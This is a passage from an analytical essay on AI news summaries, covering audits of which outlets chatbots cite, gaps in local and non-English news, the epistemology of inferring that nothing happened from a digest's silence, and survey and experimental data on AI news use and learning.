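Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, used IPPR's British data to compare AI tools with older routes to the news. He used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration calculated by squaring each outlet's percentage share and adding the results. If ten outlets have 10% each, the index is 1,000. The BBC's 41% of news links in AI Overviews would contribute 1,681 by itself. Nielsen found that all four AI tools were far more concentrated than any route in his 2017 data, including search engines,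 social media, news aggregators and direct visits to news sites.

Nielsen notes that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because most of the 2017 figures come from tracking real people in Britain, while the AI figures come from 100 invented queries. Real users ask about their football club, their town or a story a friend mentioned, which might lead a chatbot to a wider range of outlets. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but nobody can tell from these data how much of it would remain with real users.

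### Language and location

AI models may answer a question in one language using sources in another. Suzgun and colleagues found that the models' accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six BBC services they studied but only 79.3% for Hindi, where every model did worst. The models wrote Hindi fluently, and most of their mistakes came from the search. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

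One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language shipping sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered from those. A Hindi speaker would get a plausible number from a real source, with no sign that the Hindi article gave a different one. The researchers count this as an error, although the English figure may be right for a different date or definition.

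Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and models did worse on those subjects everywhere. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same subject. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search toward English pages, so people asking from India might get better results.

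AI news summaries can leave out local outlets even when the software knows where the reader is. Timothy Koskie, a researcher at the University of Sydney, collected 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot produced for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth linked to Australian media, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). Three of his seven prompts produced no Australian sources. More than half of the most-referenced websites were American.

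The university published these results in January 2026, but the summaries are older. Birmingham (2026), in *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds*, dates the research to 2024. Press coverage also mentions 2023, which is when Copilot installed itself on Koskie's computer and gave him the idea. According to notes on his conference talk at snurb.info (2025), he ran the prompts twice a day for 30 days on several computers in Sydney. Seven prompts twice a day for 31 days would give exactly 434 summaries, so the figures fit a collection period of about a month. Microsoft has since changed Copilot, so the summaries reflect an earlier version.

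The prompts explain part of the result. Copilot had suggested all seven, and they focused on global news, for example "what are the top global news stories today". CNN or the BBC may be a good source for that question, even for someone in Sydney. A fairer test would compare Copilot's links with the sources Australian editors use for world news, much of which may come from foreign agencies. But the suggestions are part of the product, and a reader who clicks on one about global news has excluded news of her own town before Copilot starts searching.

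When Copilot did use Australian sources, they were mostly large ones such as Nine, a commercial media group, and the ABC, the public broadcaster. Birmingham quotes Koskie naming the Illawarra Mercury, a regional paper, and Crikey, an independent news site, among the missing outlets. Specific places were often missing too. Koskie said in Meade's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (2026) that it was often "just Australia, rather than Ballarat or the Kimberley". He studied only Copilot for the paper, but said in Information Age's *How AI is reshaping Australian news* that preliminary work on other models was giving very similar results.

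In July 2026 Nine and Microsoft announced an agreement that lets Copilot use the text of Nine's articles beyond the previews that non-subscribers can read. It covers papers including the Sydney Morning Herald, The Age in Melbourne, the Brisbane Times and the Australian Financial Review. Copilot can now include key facts that these papers report after the preview ends. Koskie had already remarked at the conference that Copilot seemed to promote outlets with commercial ties to Microsoft. Researchers could repeat his prompts to check whether Nine's share of links has grown.

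The announcement describes access to the text and mentions no change in how Copilot ranks sources. The agreement doesn't help an article that the search doesn't return. It also won't help with news from Ballarat or the Illawarra unless Nine's papers report it, because the main titles it covers serve large cities or a national business audience. Copilot may therefore use more Australian reporting and still cover local news poorly.

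### Gaps in local news

These systems seem most likely to miss stories like the boil-water notice. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the model had found no sufficiently relevant page, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3.3%. The cases with no sufficiently relevant page clustered around very local details, and in Hindi they often involved village incidents or local administrators' decisions. Three AI models did the sorting, and all three agreed on only about half of the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but search problems far outnumber misreadings.

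These results come from the BBC, whose pages search engines index well. A small local paper may have a slow website, few links from other sites and no staff to manage crawler settings. Its reports would probably be harder to find, although none of these audits tested that directly.

The McGill audit suggests a similar gap but can't establish it. In a separate part of the study, Bridgman and Owen switched off web search and asked eight models about 2,267 Canadian news stories, recording every outlet the models named or recommended. The models recommended CBC News 1,972 times and the Montreal Gazette three times. Papers serving Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared. But the researchers had taken the stories from national outlets and favoured those with the widest coverage, so local papers were unlikely to come up anyway. Many of the recommendations also came when a model couldn't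 answer the question and directed users elsewhere.

In the audit's consumer check, the researchers tested whether ChatGPT and Claude could find two articles from French-language outlets through web search. Neither app found the Radio-Canada article, and the other article turned up only through an English version. Two articles are too few to estimate a rate, but the failure resembles the one in Hindi.

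A chatbot may also fill a gap in local news with something false. In J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, a journalism professor describes asking for Quebec news in September 2025. Gemini reported that a strike by school bus drivers had disrupted transport and credited the story to an outlet that doesn't exist. The real cause was a technical problem that had taken one manufacturer's buses off the road. A parent who read the answer would have learned that the buses weren't running, but not that there was a question about their safety.

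Some stories are missing from AI summaries because nobody reported them, which isn't the summarizer's fault. If no reporter attends a council meeting, a search for news about it may return only the council's own minutes, or nothing. Koskie points out that Australia already had regions with little or no local journalism before Copilot arrived. He fears that AI summaries will make the problem worse by reducing visits to the remaining outlets, but his data on links don't measure that effect.

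### When no summary appears

Product rules can leave people with links to news articles but no AI summary. Google withheld AI Overviews for 39 of IPPR's 100 queries, and its rule against summaries for some breaking news has the same effect. People then have to read more, but they can choose among several headlines, so the rule may reduce omissions for those who use ordinary search. It also protects them from summaries based on early reports that soon go out of date.

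The rule doesn't apply to every other product. Someone who wants a quick account of a breaking story may open a chatbot, and its answer will depend on what its search can find in the first hours. The missing summaries also limit what an audit of AI Overviews can show. IPPR's figure of 52.5% for the BBC covers only the queries for which Google chose to show a summary, and those may differ from the rest in subject or urgency.

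### Who chose the stories

These audits show a good deal about outlets but much less about which stories AI tools leave out, because in most of the audits the researchers chose the subject before using the tool.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Minici and colleagues | 24 topics | Which outlets the models linked to |
| IPPR | 100 news queries | Which outlets the tools cited |
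| Bridgman and Owen, with web search | Questions about 140 articles | Whether answers contained the articles' reporting |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 questions about details | Correct answers and citations |
| Koskie's Copilot study | Seven broad prompts | Which outlets, people and places appeared |

Someone who asks a chatbot about condo projects at Toronto's malls already knows there is a story, so the chatbot may answer badly but can't leave the subject out. Only Koskie's prompts let the software choose the day's news freely. He counted the sources and places in the summaries but didn't compile a list of important stories and check which were missing. None of the five studies can therefore show how often an AI digest omits a story that an editor would have included.

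A study of that question would need editors as well as AI tools. Suppose researchers ask an assistant each morning for the five most important stories in a town, and two local editors independently pick five from the same day's news. On an average day, the assistant's list might share two stories with each editor's. How poor that result is depends on how much the editors agree with each other. The assistant is one story short of their level of agreement if they share three stories, and three short if they share all five.

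Such a study could establish that a story is missing but often couldn't explain why, because consumer products don't show outside auditors the pages they rejected.

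## What readers infer when a summary says nothing

Readers usually don't know which stories a digest has missed, unlike an auditor who is checking for a particular one. A reader may even take an omission as good news, assuming that the tap water is fine because this morning's digest doesn't mention it. Concluding that something didn't happen because a news source didn't mention it is called an inference from silence. People often make such inferences, and many are sound.

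### When silence is good evidence

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the thought behind these inferences and used it as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates it with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. Victoria reasons as follows:

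1. If Canada had declared war, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I haven't heard about it.
3. So Canada hasn't declared war.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, and Victoria can easily confirm the second. The first, which Goldberg calls a truth-to-testimony conditional, can be false, but it is true for Victoria because several newspapers would report a war at once.

In a second example, Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, overhears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, and racial injustice has made Jim's news sources unreliable on this subject. Jim reasons as Victoria does, but his first premise is false. The same newspaper might be reliable about baseball, so a reader has to consider how well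 a source covers the particular subject, not just its general reputation.

### Five conditions, applied to a digest

In his 2010 book *Relying on Others*, Goldberg gives five conditions that together make a belief inferred from a source's silence reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided the belief is true and not merely by luck. An AI digest can fail to meet any of these conditions.

Someone else must be likely to report the event (the source-existence condition), because a digest does no reporting of its own. Water companies publish boil-water notices, but in a town without a local paper, there may be nobody to write about a council meeting. A digest's silence about that meeting is no evidence that nothing happened there, however good the software is.

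The source must also reliably uncover and publish news on the subject (reliable coverage), which is probably the hardest condition for a digest to meet. The search may never return the local paper's page, and even if it does, the digest may drop the water notice to make room for election news. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that nothing happened when there is a lot of other news, and readers can't tell how busy the day was from a list that always has five items.

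Under the sufficient-interval condition, the source needs long enough to find and report the news, and the reader's expectations have to match how long that takes. Victoria might expect to see news of a war within an hour. A digest that runs at seven in the morning can't include a notice issued at nine, so a resident who thinks back to the digest at lunch can't infer anything about her water from the missing notice. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) point out in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that news often passes along a chain, for example from a reporter in the field to a global agency and then to a national one. A scheduled digest lengthens the chain, because a crawler has to find the page and the reader has to wait for the next run.

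The silence condition requires only that the reader has not come across a report, but partial reports complicate it. Suppose the digest mentions possible water contamination but names only one of the three affected districts. A resident of another district has seen a report about the water, yet she may conclude that her own street is safe because the digest doesn't mention her district. Readers can make the same inference from any missing detail. If a summary of a drug trial doesn't mention side effects, some readers will assume there weren't any.

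The last condition, receptivity, is that the reader would see whatever the source reported. Victoria needs a working internet connection. The digest's reader has to open the digest, read to the end and expand any collapsed cards, and her phone must not have silenced the alert.

When a digest leaves out the local paper's story about the water, which of these conditions failed depends on what the reader counts as her source. If it is the paper, which did report the news, receptivity failed. If it is the digest, its coverage was unreliable. The first case suggests how readers might come to expect too much of a digest. Its links carry the names of well-known newspapers, so a reader may assume it covers everything they do, although she receives only a few of their stories.

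Pedersen and Kallestrup state the ideal as a rule that, for a high proportion of claims on some subject, a person who relies on a source has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. Where the rule holds, having no evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. A digest may come close to this for claims such as "Canada has declared war", but probably not for claims such as "my district has a boil-water notice", because digests leave out many true claims of that kind.

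Goldberg treats justified belief separately from knowledge. To be justified, a person must be sensitive to whether the way news circulates in her community makes the five conditions likely to hold, so she can be justified and still be wrong. If *The New York Times* happened to be unable to report wars for one hour, Victoria's belief during that hour would still be reasonable, because her premise is true often enough. A reader whose excellent digest fails once is in the same position. It is harder to see how a reader could be justified if she has no idea whether her digest searches local papers.

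### How much silence is worth

The strength of an inference from silence can be calculated. Suppose that after a storm, a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that the water company has issued a notice. She reads her digest and finds nothing about it. Let *r* be the reporting rate, the share of such notices that the digest reports, and assume that it never reports a notice that doesn't exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

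P(notice | silence) = 0.05 × (1 − r) / (0.05 × (1 − r) + 0.95).

If 500 of 10,000 such mornings have a notice, a digest that reports 95% of notices misses 25. It also mentions none on the 9,500 mornings without a notice, so there was a notice on 25 of the 9,525 mornings when the digest mentions none, or about 0.3%. For a digest that reports 60% of notices, the figure is 200 of 9,700, or about 2%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real digests.

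| Reporting rate | Chance of a notice after silence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 5.0% |

A reader who assumes a rate of 95% when the true rate is 60% underestimates the chance about eightfold. The eight comes from the shares that the two digests miss, 40% and 5%. In terms of odds, the rule is simply

odds after silence = odds before × share of events missed,

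so the error in the odds is exactly eightfold whether the event was likely or unlikely to begin with. Rates of 95% and 99% sound nearly the same, but silence from the first digest leaves about five times as much risk as silence from the second.

A 2% chance is still small, and for many purposes the mistake is harmless, but it matters when it changes what the reader does. Suppose she thinks it worth a minute to check the water company's website whenever the chance of a notice is above 1%. She won't check if she believes the chance is 0.3%, though she would if she knew it was 2%.

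Even a mediocre digest's silence is some evidence, since it cut the chance from 5% to about 2%. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer (2024) objects to the common view that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when one would strongly expect to find evidence. Brewer argues that researchers who study the distant past use absences as evidence, although they typically don't have that expectation. The calculation also works with a low reporting rate, as long as that rate is accurate.

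If a summary has no chance of reporting an event, its silence is no evidence that the event didn't happen. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, recall Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind. The same is true of a digest's silence about the water notice if the only site with the notice is missing from its index.

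An average rate can hide such gaps. Suppose that over a year a reader would care about 90 national stories and 10 local ones, and her digest reports 88 of the national stories and two of the local ones. If she relied on its overall rate of 90%, she would put the chance of a water notice after silence at 0.5%. But the notice is local, and the local rate is 20%, so the chance is 4%, barely lower than before the silence. Jim made this mistake when he used his newspaper's general reliability to judge a claim about the police.

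### Why the reporting rate is hard to learn

Readers can learn how accurate a digest is by comparing its statements with the linked articles. But when the digest leaves out an event, the omission gives them no reason to check, so they learn about the event only from another source, if at all.

This makes a digest look better than it is. Suppose 20 events in a year matter to a reader, and her digest reports 12 of them, a rate of 60%. She later hears about two of the eight it missed. As far as she can tell, there were 14 events and the digest reported 12, or 86%. In general,

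apparent rate = r / (r + d × (1 − r)),

where *d* is the share of missed events that she eventually learns about. If *d* is about 8%, a digest with a true rate of 60% appears to have a rate of 95%, which is exactly the mistake in the example above. If *d* is zero, every digest appears perfect.

Checking the statements in a digest doesn't correct this, because it tests only whether they match their sources. A reader who follows the links for a month and finds every statement accurate may trust the digest more, which could make her less likely to look elsewhere.

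Because serious local events are rare, chance can also mislead readers about how much a digest leaves out. If there are three such events in a year, a digest with a 60% chance of reporting each one, independently of the others, has about a 22% chance of reporting all three. In that case, even a reader who learned of every event could reasonably think her digest was excellent, and the company might replace the model before she had seen enough events to find out otherwise.

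Asking a chatbot directly helps somewhat. If the resident asks whether there is a boil-water notice in Ashby and the chatbot says it found no reports, she can at least infer that it searched for one, though it may not have. But the answer can be true even if the notice is on a page that the search didn't return. It also sounds more reassuring than a digest that never mentioned water.

### Depending on others

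It would be bad advice to tell readers to avoid the problem by following every news source themselves, for reasons John Hardwig gives in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), an essay on trusting experts. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig therefore argues that someone who lacks the evidence for a claim can still reasonably believe it, as long as she has good grounds for thinking that another person has that evidence.

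This account works well for what a digest reports. A reader has reason to trust the linked newspaper, whose reporter had reason to trust the water company's laboratory. Hardwig adds that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence, as the laboratory does here. So relying on the digest for this fact is no stranger than relying on the newspaper.

Hardwig's account works less well for what a digest omits. In that account, B's reasons for believing A are reasons to think that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. If a digest doesn't mention a reader's water, perhaps no person or program checked on it. The wire editor whom White studied in 1949 had at least handled the dispatches he rejected. A summarizer may have scored a notice about the water and ranked it too low to include, or its search may never have returned the page. In the second case, the reader's belief that her water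 is safe rests on no inquiry, but the digest looks the same to her in both cases.

Hardwig goes further and argues that a layperson can't rationally refuse to defer to an expert she acknowledges. That conclusion doesn't extend to silence, because the digest contains no claim for her to defer to. His strongest reason for deference doesn't apply either. Hardwig couldn't follow the mathematics behind relativity however hard he tried, but a resident can read a water company's website. She depends on the digest because her time and attention are limited. That is a good reason to rely on its selection for most of her news, but not to trust its silence on a question she could settle in a minute.

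### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people can lose touch with relevant information in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. In an epistemic bubble, some relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident, as may happen to someone who gets news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, people dismiss the opposing views they hear because they have learned to distrust outsiders, as when a favourite radio host has convinced a listener that all other media lie.

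Nguyen bases his definition of a bubble on Goldberg's idea of coverage, and his example shows that reliable sources aren't enough. He imagines a social network made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. From them he might learn about every new development in the New York art world and still miss that his country was sliding into fascism. None of the professors would have told him anything false; the fault lies in the network, which he built for friendship and then used for news.

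An AI digest that leaves out a local paper creates a bubble in this sense. When ChatGPT's answers left out the BBC, for example, the likely cause was a blocked crawler, and users had no new reason to distrust the BBC. Nguyen also cites Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, who argue that personalized online filters are especially hard to allow for because many users don't know they exist and most can't see how they work.

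Nguyen considers bubbles fairly fragile because a person in one can come across the missing information and has no prior reason to reject it. This seems right at first for the water notice, since a resident who hears about it from a neighbour stops drinking from the tap.

But an inference from silence can make a bubble harder to break. Victoria and Jim both used silence to reject what a colleague had told them. The resident could likewise dismiss her neighbour's remark about a notice, reasoning that the digest would have included it. Suppose the neighbour would be 20 times as likely to mention a notice if there were one as if there weren't. Her remark alone should raise the chance of a notice from 5% to about 51%. If the resident then assumes that the digest reports 95% of notices, its silence lowers the chance back to 5%, and she will probably ignore her neighbour. With the true rate of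 60%, the chance would be about 30%, and she should certainly check. She doesn't generally distrust her neighbour, so this isn't an echo chamber, but her misplaced confidence in the digest leads her to discount an outside source in much the same way.

A second digest may not help a reader decide what a story's absence from the first one means. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further support for the headline. Likewise, if two digests draw on the same index, a story's absence from both is little or no more informative than its absence from one.

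### Do readers really infer anything from silence?

One might object that this gives readers too much credit, since most people skim a digest without stopping to think about what didn't happen.

Young and colleagues provide some evidence that people can reason well from silence. In their main experiment, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about a tax reform. The politician's own government had passed the reform, so the politician would presumably have liked to call it a success. Participants leaned towards thinking that the reform hadn't increased the nation's wealth when the politician ignored a question about whether it had, and that it had worsened the nation's debt when the ignored question was about debt. These inferences were stronger when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior politician with less expertise,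 and when the exchange took place in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than on the street.

The researchers had built a model that applies Bayes' rule to a speaker's likely motives. They asked 49 other people how biased, expert and constrained each politician was likely to be, and fed the answers into the model. Its predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average judgments across the eight dialogues.

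This only partly answers the objection. In each dialogue, a character pointed out that the politician had said nothing, but nobody tells a digest's readers what it left out. The participants were also judging a person who had heard a question and chosen not to answer it. Omissions from a digest usually have more mundane causes, such as a low ranking or a page missing from the index. If readers interpret these omissions as they would a well-informed person's silence, they will probably give them too much weight, though the experiment didn't test this.

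Outside the laboratory, people do infer things from a tool's silence, especially when they have asked it to watch for something. Bhutani had asked ChatGPT to watch for new code in his software project, so when several days passed without a notification, he took that to mean there was none.

Many other readers will infer nothing, but this doesn't protect them. A resident who never thinks about whether her water is safe drinks it just as she would if she had concluded that it was. Whether the digest is to blame depends on what she would have done without it. If she gave up the local paper because the digest seemed to replace it, she missed a warning because of the omission, but if she never followed local news, she is no worse off.

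### News that arrives by other routes

A better objection is that important news, such as news of a war, reaches people without a digest. Friends mention it, other apps send alerts, and a water company may text its customers.

The calculation can include other sources of news, because it depends on the share of events that the reader misses altogether. Suppose the digest reports 60% of events and she hears about 90% of the rest elsewhere. She then misses 4%, and if she hears nothing from any source, the chance that an event has happened is about 0.2%, slightly lower than with the 95% digest alone. A digest with large gaps may therefore do little harm to people who talk to their neighbours and glance at a few headlines.

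But other routes tend to miss the same stories as the digest. Nearly every digest covers a war, and people also hear about it in many other ways, so other routes are most reliable for the stories that digests rarely omit. A digest can easily miss a notice for three districts, and few people outside those districts will mention it. If other routes bring the resident only 30% of the notices the digest misses, she misses 28% of all notices, and when she hears nothing, the chance that there is a notice is about 1.5%. These figures also depend on how often she checks other sources and whether the people she talks to rely on the same digest.

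Other ways of getting the news can also be slow. A resident who hears about the notice from a neighbour on Thursday may have been drinking the water since Monday.

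## How far people depend on AI summaries, and the effects on what they know

People depend on a summarizer when they rely on it and have no other way of learning what it omits. A resident who uses a digest but hears about the boil-water notice from her neighbour doesn't depend on the digest completely. Surveys seldom measure dependence. They usually cover how often people use AI for news, whether they trust it and whether they open the links, and the answers can be a poor guide to how much people depend on it.

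One person might read an AI digest every morning along with two newspapers, so she uses AI heavily but depends on it little. Another may distrust chatbots but still depend on one for news of a burglary on his street, because the AI summary above his search results is the only account he can find. A third may trust her digest and never open a link, but she would still hear about a serious problem with the water supply because her sister works for the water company and would call her.

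Opening the links in a digest is only a partial safeguard, since it doesn't show readers the stories the digest left out. Dependence also varies by subject. Someone who has five sources for national politics may rely only on an AI assistant for local news.

### How many people get news from AI

In June 2026 the Reuters Institute reported that 10% of people across its global survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was highest among "news lovers", the most intensive news consumers, 18% of whom used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. Use was also higher in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (5%).

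Keen readers probably depend on chatbots the least, since they have other sources. Many also use chatbots for stories they already know about. Of those who used chatbots for news, 42% asked follow-up questions and 35% used them to get the latest news. The chatbot does much of the choosing only when people use it for the latest news. Since 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, about 3.5% let a chatbot choose some of their news that week.

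American figures are similar. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% said they did so often, while 65% said they never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes an earlier Pew poll in which the same share of Americans, 1%, said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news.

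Far more people see AI summaries without having chosen to. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a later Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, which Simon co-wrote. In the previous week, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary from a news outlet. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of the increase may come from people noticing them more.

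In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. According to its *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% said they did, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure.

None of these figures gives the share of people who read AI summaries of news. The search figures include people who looked up recipes and opening hours. The chatbot figures leave out people who never open ChatGPT but read news summaries above their search results. That group could be large, because seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Wang and Reed, 2026). Often they want to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. The second source they use to find what the first one missed may then be an AI summary.

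### How much people trust it

In the Reuters Institute's global sample, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. But Simon reports that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers.

The two surveys might seem to describe different groups, since the first refers only to "AI chatbot users". But its overall figure works only if those users make up about a tenth of the sample:

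0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

A tenth of people use chatbots for news, so both surveys seem to describe much the same kind of person. The gap between their results could come from the choice of countries or from the questions, since people may well trust the answers they got last week more than they trust AI news in general.

People who trust chatbots are much more likely to use them for news, but trust isn't the main reason they give. In Simon's survey, 64% said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and only 21% because the information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. Even among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they at least sometimes came across information they thought was inaccurate. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that AI drafts and a human editor checks, 29% of these users found it easy to tell what was true, and 36%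 found it difficult.

All these questions concern what the AI tells people. A reader can distrust half the sentences in her digest and still assume that it would have mentioned a serious problem with her water. A survey could test for this assumption by asking people how sure they would be that nothing had happened in their town if their digest didn't mention the town. People who are quick to spot errors might be no more cautious than others in their answers.

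### What the 4% click-through figure means

Publishers and researchers often use clicks as a sign of whether readers check a summary. One figure is particularly easy to misread. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. This can sound as though 96% of chatbot users rarely look at the source. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share is

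4% / 9% ≈ 44%.

Both percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be between about 37% and 53%. The Institute used the full sample to compare chatbots with search engines (19%) and social media (17%), which many more people use for news. Most of the gap between 4% and 19% therefore reflects the small number of chatbot users. In the UK, where the figure was 1%, rounding alone makes any such calculation nearly meaningless.

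The 44% may be too high, because people can forget what they did or give the answer that makes them look careful. It is also a share of people, not of stories. Someone who "often" clicks might open a link for one story in five, and the boil-water notice could easily be among the other four.

Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Chapekis and Lieb, 2025) analysed the browsing records of Americans who had agreed to share them, using data from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

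The 1% and the 44% can both be right, because Pew counted visits to Google pages on any subject, while the Reuters Institute asked people about their habits with chatbots and news. Someone may often open sources when asking a chatbot about a war but never when searching Google for a cake recipe.

Pew's comparison also can't show how many clicks the summaries prevented. Google shows a summary when its systems predict that one will help, so searches with summaries differ in other ways from searches without them. Someone who types a newspaper's name into Google wants to visit its website and will click the link regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not need to click anything. If the first kind of search rarely produces a summary, the 15% click rate without summaries will be higher than the 8% rate with them even if summaries have no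 effect.

Another difference may make the effect of AI summaries look smaller than it is. A blog post titled *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* points out that Pew grouped together all the searches without an AI summary, which made up 82% of the total. Some of those result pages had older features, such as snippets, that also answer a question without a click. AI summaries might therefore reduce clicks by more than seven percentage points compared with a plain list of links. Even without a summary, people left 85% of the pages without clicking on a result, so people commonly didn't check sources long before AI.

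### Why a summary can feel sufficient

People usually stop reading when they think that reading more isn't worth the time. A well-written summary can make them stop sooner, even if it leaves out what they need, because it seems complete.

Suppose a reader learns from a summary that the water company has ordered households in three districts to boil their water. She will probably want to know which districts. Now suppose she reads instead that the company has apologised after a pump failed and that repairs will cost £2 million. This summary leaves out more, including the order to boil water, but it seems complete because nothing in it prompts a question.

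Survey answers fit this idea only loosely. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they clicked through to a source, 51% of chatbot users said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. The Institute suggests that chatbot users may be slightly more satisfied with the amount of information they already have. Chatbot users were also more likely to click to verify the news or find out about its source. Doubt about a statement can therefore lead readers to the original article, where they may find omissions they weren't looking for.

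AI summaries may also affect what people know by sparing them effort. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites a warning by Shah and Bender that such systems remove useful friction and may make people mentally lazy. A reader who compares several search results can see that one report includes a fact another omits, and so learn that no single account is complete. She can't make that comparison from a summary that has already merged the reports.

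A reader who feels that a summary has told her enough is sometimes right. If she only wanted the result of an election, she has it. If she would never have read the full article, even a poor summary leaves her knowing more than before. She learns less when a summary replaces something better that she would otherwise have read.

### Two experiments on learning

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI answer or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else.

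People who had used AI felt they had learned less, and they put less effort into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter, less original and contained fewer facts. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used were less likely to want to follow it. The difference remained when both groups had the same core facts, so missing information can't be the whole cause. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine information themselves. Adding live web links to the AI answers didn't remove the difference, which suggests that the people using AI treated the answer as enough.

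Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, seem to have found that people can learn more from an AI summary than from a text based on experts' writing. In spring 2024 they gave 193 Americans a text of about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read a blog post adapted from one by experts at the University of Washington, and half read a summary by ChatGPT. Everyone then answered the same factual questions, and the readers of the AI summary got more right.

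A larger experiment with about 1,900 participants compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles and added another event, a student protest movement. The AI summaries again performed better. Neither telling people that AI had written the text nor giving the summary a political slant changed this result. The benefit appeared across levels of education, income and digital skill.

The researchers first had ChatGPT write five questions that the experts' text could answer. In a new session, they gave ChatGPT those questions and answers and told it to include the information in its summary, so that both texts would contain the same basic facts. This is a sensible way to test whether AI writes more memorably than people, but it rules out the omissions that can occur in ordinary use, when a chatbot isn't told what its reader will later need.

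### Why the results differ

Both results can be true, because the experiments measured different things. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a single text and tested whether they remembered particular facts. Melumad and Yun compared a ready-made answer with a set of links and looked at how people could use what they had learned. Someone can remember that the Seattle strike involved 65,000 workers without being able to explain why it ended.

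The effect also depends on what the summary replaces. Someone who reads one summary instead of one article is in much the same position as the readers in the Seattle experiment. Someone who used to compare four reports and now reads one AI answer is closer to Melumad and Yun's participants, and probably has more to lose.

Neither experiment shows how clearer writing weighs against missing facts. A simple calculation does:

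facts learned = facts in the text × share the reader remembers

In a hypothetical example, an article contains ten important facts, and its readers remember half of them, or five. A summary includes only four of the ten, and its readers remember 80% of those, or about three.

| | Facts in the text | Share remembered | Facts learned | Of the four facts in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 10 | 50% | 5 | 2 |
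| Summary | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Summary readers would score higher on a quiz about the four facts that appear in both texts, 3.2 to 2, but article readers would score higher on a quiz about all ten, 5 to 3.2. Karell and colleagues gave the first kind of quiz. For summary readers to match article readers on all ten facts, the summary would need to include at least 6.25 of them, assuming its readers still remembered 80%. Someone who would only have glanced at the article and learned two facts would score higher on both quizzes by reading the summary.

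A summary of an article about a boil-water notice might include four of the article's ten facts but leave out the name of the reader's district. She would then be worse off with the summary than with the article, however well she remembered those four facts.

### Effects on opinions

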